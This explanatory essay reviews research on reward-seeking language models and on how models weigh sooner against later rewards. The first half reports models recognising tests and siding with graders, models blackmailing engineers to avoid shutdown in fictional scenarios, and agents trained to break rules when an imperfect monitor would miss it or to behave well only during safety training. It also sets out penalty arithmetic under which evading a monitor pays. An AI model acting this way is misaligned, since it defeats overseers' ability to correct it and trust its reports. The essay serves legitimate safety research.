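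The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the fine-tuning may not have worked well enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked.

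Some models can also recognise such tests. When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt instead of teaching them through documents, one model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. A reward-seeker could therefore appear to care about users. Fine-tuning is meant to avoid this problem, and the researchers found no clear case of a model doubting its new beliefs. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models.

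The method also doesn't show how far ahead a reward-seeker looks. A model would follow the grader whether it wanted a high score for its own sake or as a way to protect a long-term goal. In Carlsmith's terms, the late checkpoint could therefore be a reward-on-the-episode seeker or a schemer, or it could have a mixture of motives. To tell these apart, researchers would need a situation in which the model could gain something after the episode by giving up reward during it.

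### How large a penalty has to be

Developers can try to prevent forbidden behaviour by penalising it, but a monitor does not catch every case. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects that they have broken a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

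gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty.

This condition is familiar from the economics of crime. *Alignment as equilibrium design* applies the same reasoning to AI, starting from Gary Becker's model of a "rational offender", who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. It succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it uses a forbidden tool, a gain of 0.5 on average. If a monitor detects 20% of violations, the penalty must be above 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for following the rules to have the higher expected return. With a penalty of 2, using the tool has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 from following the rules. With a penalty of 3, the expected return from using the tool falls to 0.3.

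The penalty must be larger if it comes late. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, a penalty counts for only 37% of its size, so it would have to be above 6.8. With γ = 0.9 and the same delay, it would have to be above 94,000. If the inspection comes after the episode ends, the penalty has no effect on the return. A short horizon can therefore remove the deterrent effect of an inspection as well as the agent's reason to make long-term plans.

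A penalty can be too large, because monitors also raise false alarms. If the monitor in the example wrongly flags 5% of attempts that follow the rules, following them returns 0.4 − 0.05 × penalty. This is negative for any penalty above 8, so an agent that earns 0 by doing nothing would do better not to try, like the self-driving car that stayed parked. False alarms also raise the smallest penalty that deters violations, from 2.5 to 0.5 / (0.2 − 0.05), or about 3.3. The penalty therefore has to be between 3.3 and 8. If the monitor detected only 10% of violations, the lower limit would be 10, which is above the upper limit of 8, so no penalty would make following the rules the best choice.

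Even a penalty of the right size may not teach the agent why the rule exists. Baum argues that when breaking safety rules increases reward, training can favour agents that treat the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, such as a chain of thought that rationalises breaking a rule, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself. If the agent became harder to catch with further training, a penalty that was once large enough could become too small.

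Separate safety training may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary task training may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Baum's argument concerns incentives, so it shows what training could favour rather than what a particular model has learned. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour in the promise task is some evidence that this kind of conditional honesty can occur.

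### Teaching reasons instead of answers

A developer can also try to change the motive more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied how well different kinds of safety training carry over to new situations. Earlier research had shown that models from several companies would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a series of research summaries, training a model on similar scenarios until it behaves well in them suppresses the behaviour that the test measures but does not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. It also makes the test less useful, because developers can no longer infer much about the model from a good score.

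Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked quite different from the test. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

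In the advice training, someone else faced the dilemma, so a model could not do well in the test just by repeating a learned answer. This suggests that the training changed more than the model's response to one kind of scenario. But the result does not fully distinguish a change of motive from reward-seeking. A model that recognises a fictional dilemma as a test may behave well because it expects the grader to approve, and training on ethical advice could have taught it what graders approve of.

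OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before its final stages of training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken a motive that developers instilled earlier, so they need to check a model's motives again after each stage of training.

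Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking a model's motives is also becoming harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss why it acted. In response, Lindsey's team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, both to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to trace its cause.

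## How language models weigh sooner against later

Training a language model with γ = 1 determines how the tokens of a response share credit for its score, but not whether the model will prefer $65 today or $85 in a month. The finished model has no setting for a discount factor over days or years, so researchers infer one from the model's choices, as psychologists do with people.

### Estimating patience from choices about money

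The usual method is to offer a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, many times over, and to fit the answers with a hyperbolic discount curve:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the sum, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed sum is worth now, and k measures impatience. A sum delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as the same sum received now.

Suppose the choice is between $65 now and $85 in 30 days. With k = 0.013, the later sum is worth 85 / (1 + 0.013 × 30), or about $61, so taking the money now is better. With k = 0.005, the later sum is worth about $74, so waiting is better. The options are equally good at k = (85/65 − 1) / 30, or about 0.0103. A single answer shows only whether k is above or below 0.0103, so a researcher needs many questions with different break-even points to narrow down k.

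In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 choices of this kind. Psychologists had already used it to compare heroin patients with a control group. The last column of the table shows how many answers fit the estimated k.

| Who answered | k | Days until a sum loses half its value | Consistent answers |
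|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 | 94% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than the human controls. The threefold figure comes from Qwen3-4B when it was instructed to play a heroin user. Without that instruction, the models discounted the future five to eight times less steeply than the controls.

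### When the answers do not fit one curve

A second experiment on the same model gave a very different result. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues fixed the immediate sum and the delay and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where Qwen3-4B's answer switched. Each switching point gives a value of k. The median k was 0.018 and the mean 0.076, so by this measure the model was less patient than the human controls.

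Some of the answers made no economic sense. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. The search found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions when the model reasoned, compared with 26 when it answered directly. In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, though its reasoning favored taking the money now in both cases. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of switching points found from 8 to 12.

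Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found similar inconsistency in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They offered the models sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. Someone who discounts the future should demand a larger premium for a longer delay, but most of the models did not. Qwen3-4B even accepted a smaller premium for a longer delay.

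Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required more for longer delays, but how much more depended on whether its reasoning mode was on. Reasoning had made models more consistent in Tak and colleagues' general tests of rational choice, so the disorder in their choices about time is not just a general failure to compare options.

### More consistent choices in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 descriptions and presenting each pair in both orders. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models' choices between sooner and later rewards follow hyperbolic curves.

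Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, describe that result more cautiously, as suggesting possible hyperbolic discounting. In their own test, they asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and looked for the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

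The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.89, and effective horizons of roughly 27 and 9 years. Fish and colleagues also scored how well a single rate described each model's choices, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. All but one model scored at least 0.80, GPT-5 scored 0.98, and newer models tended to score higher.

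When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested chose accordingly at least 94% of the time, so they could do the arithmetic. In another check, of six models, adding one of 36 names for the user barely changed the implied rate, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. But a name is a small change, and this check doesn't show whether a model would use the same rate for its own money or in another kind of decision.

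A constant interest rate means exponential discounting, but a good fit to one rate does not rule out hyperbolic discounting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview discounted the future more steeply over one month than its overall rate of 11.3% implied. A hyperbolic curve would produce this pattern, and so would a fixed cost of arranging to be paid later, which matters most when the interest is small.

The two methods also give different estimates of how patient the models are. For each estimate, the table shows how much money a model would require later to give up $100 today.

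| Estimate | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human controls, questionnaire | $139 | $575 |
| Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | $105 | $158 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *EconEvals* | $101 | $112 |
| GPT-5 mini, *EconEvals* | $100.31 | $104 |

Claude appears very patient compared with people on the questionnaire, but its answers still imply that it would require $58 for a year's wait, about five times what the most impatient model in *EconEvals* required. The versions of Claude may differ, and the questionnaire's one-year figures are extrapolated from shorter delays. Even so, describing a model as "more patient than people" does little to predict how it would respond to a particular offer.

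### Choosing an option that arrives too late

How patient to be is a matter of preference, but a deadline can make one choice wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and stated a time horizon within which the outcome had to count. If the horizon is two years, the larger sum arrives too late to count, much as a reward after the end of an episode adds nothing to the return. A model should then choose the $20,000, however patient it is.

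Each model answered 960 prompts, one for each combination of ten horizons (including no horizon), three larger sums, eight descriptions of the situation, two label styles and both orders of the options. The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger sum.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
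| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

With deadlines of one, two and five years, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Most of the small open models were right less than half the time.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B without a reasoning mode, almost always chose whichever option came first, which is why it appears undecided in the table. With a two-year deadline, reversing the order changed its answer every time. The size of the larger sum, which ranged from $100,000 to $500,000, made almost no difference. Yet the model's internal activity distinguished time horizons from seconds to centuries, so it had information about the deadline that it did not use properly when choosing.

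Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models passed by following a simple rule: choose the smaller sum whenever the deadline is under ten years. The switch at ten years is weak evidence for this, because the larger sum was always paid at ten years and a model that understood the deadline would switch there too. The results for longer deadlines are stronger evidence. Both options arrive in time whether the deadline is 10 years or 20, so the choice should be the same. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always took the larger sum at 10 years and chose largely by the options' position at longer deadlines. They may have matched the ten years in the deadline to the ten years in the option. Varying the payment date would better test whether they understood the deadline.

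### Why the results conflict

The order of the options can also make a model appear to have a moderate preference. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger, later sum 55% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when that sum came second and only 17% when it came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. Most of these studies average over both orders, which removes the effect from the mean but can produce a figure that doesn't reflect the model's choices in either order. In *EconEvals*, strong order effects would have lowered a model's consistency score, so the high scores suggest that these effects were smaller there.

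The studies also differ in whose money is at stake. In *EconEvals* the models chose for a user, so a sensible model would consider what the user could earn by investing the $100. The models' rates of 4% to 11% are close to ordinary investment returns and may reflect financial knowledge more than patience. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models what they themselves would prefer. A model has no use for $100 in either study, but only the *EconEvals* question has a conventional answer.

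Models also imitate people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices involving about 20 cents and a few weeks' delay. The models had to return only the number of the first choice in which they would wait. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, and compared prompts telling the model to be future-oriented with prompts telling it to be present-oriented.

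Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the maximum difference of 0.33 between the two instructions. GPT-4o became more impatient when told to be future-oriented. Some other models gave the same number every time or gave scattered answers. This may be partly due to the format, since a model without a reasoning mode had to compare eight choices and reply with a single digit.

The two successful models were patient in the role of a finance minister and impatient in the role of someone living through a disaster. They also favoured later rewards when told to answer as an AI, which Mazyaki and colleagues take to mean that the models had come to see themselves as future-oriented. But the models may have been playing the role of a patient AI, as they had played a patient minister.

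A model imitating a person does not always choose as that person would. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in the role of a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 at once, giving as a reason that the delay might help with impulse control. Real heroin patients were less willing to wait than the controls. The model seems to have drawn on advice about recovery rather than on how patients behave. Human writing contains both, along with much discussion of hyperbolic discounting, so a model's discount curve could look human either because the model has that preference or because it imitates people well.

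The studies also tested models of different sizes. Tak and colleagues found disorder mostly in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while *EconEvals* covered much larger commercial models. Size explains part of the conflict, but not why Qwen3-4B looked patient on the questionnaire and impatient when Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum.

### Changing time preference from inside

Since prompts don't reliably control a model's patience, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change patience directly. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on short-term and long-term answers and calculated the average difference between the two, called a steering vector. They then added this vector to the model's activity while it ran. The answers contained no explicit words about time, so that the vector would capture more than vocabulary.

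A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy using the model's 26th layer, but adding the vector there had little effect. The vector worked best when added between layers 19 and 22. At layer 22, the strongest setting in the main tests multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% probability to 77%.

The vector also affected longer texts. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and about deadlines if steered towards the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers to 13 prompts of this kind from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). The largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7. Stronger steering than this made the text incoherent.

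This shows that the model's internal activity influences how it writes about time, but part of the effect may be a change of vocabulary. The grading criteria counted explicit time-related words, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgement. The tests also did not measure whether steering made the model better at respecting a deadline. A vector that simply pushes the model towards the long term should make it worse at this when the larger sum arrives after the deadline.

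### From money questions to long tasks

Developers mainly want to know whether an agent will sacrifice a good result later for a quick one now. Taken literally, the discount rates above are little help in predicting this. At 5% a year, an hour's delay reduces the value of a reward by about 0.0006%. Even with the human controls' k of 0.013, the reduction is only 0.05%. If a coding agent skips the tests to finish an hour early, impatience of this size cannot be the reason. A length penalty in training or a grader that fails to detect the missing tests is a more likely explanation.

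An agent might instead discount by the number of steps, since a language model doesn't experience a month passing between two lines of text. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested waiting over many turns with a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each simulated minute, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose between eating the marshmallow, for a reward of 1, and waiting. If it waited for about 20 minutes, it earned 2. An agent that discounts exponentially should wait if its γ is above about 0.966 per minute.

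In 19,200 runs, the model waited to the end 75.9% of the time. It ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 12.5% of runs and at a later one in most of the rest. Discounting alone, whether exponential or hyperbolic, cannot explain the later failures. The reward for waiting gets closer every minute while the immediate reward stays the same, so an agent that was willing to wait at first has even more reason to wait afterwards.

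Most of the impatience came from the roles that Manakina and colleagues assigned to the models. Each minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed the instructions about age and craving, nearly every run reached the end. The odds of giving in were 42% higher when the model had to question itself before deciding than when this was optional, and 22% lower when it could not see what other agents had done.

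Small risks also add up over long tasks. Among the runs that got past the first decision, about 13% gave in during the next 19 minutes, an average of about 0.75% per minute. A single question about money would probably miss a tendency that weak, but an agent that makes hundreds of decisions could act on it at some point. But the marshmallow test is a poor substitute for real work, since a model only had to say it was waiting.

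*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to real work by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. The models picked the short version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. A discount rate applies to a delay regardless of the work that fills it, so impatience alone would not produce this difference. A dislike of certain kinds of work, or an imitation of such a dislike, explains it better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that language models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, and that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask.

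Fish and colleagues say it is an open question whether the interest rates in *EconEvals* carry over to other settings, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents and conversations of several turns to future work. A patient answer about money in ten years is also no evidence that a model has a goal extending beyond the episode, because a model without such a goal can give the same answer. A more direct test would give the same model both the money questions and a long task in which it could repeatedly stop for a partial reward. Researchers could vary the number of remaining steps separately from the amount and kind of work to find out whether the model was avoiding delay, effort or tedium. They could then check whether its answers about money had predicted its behavior in the task.
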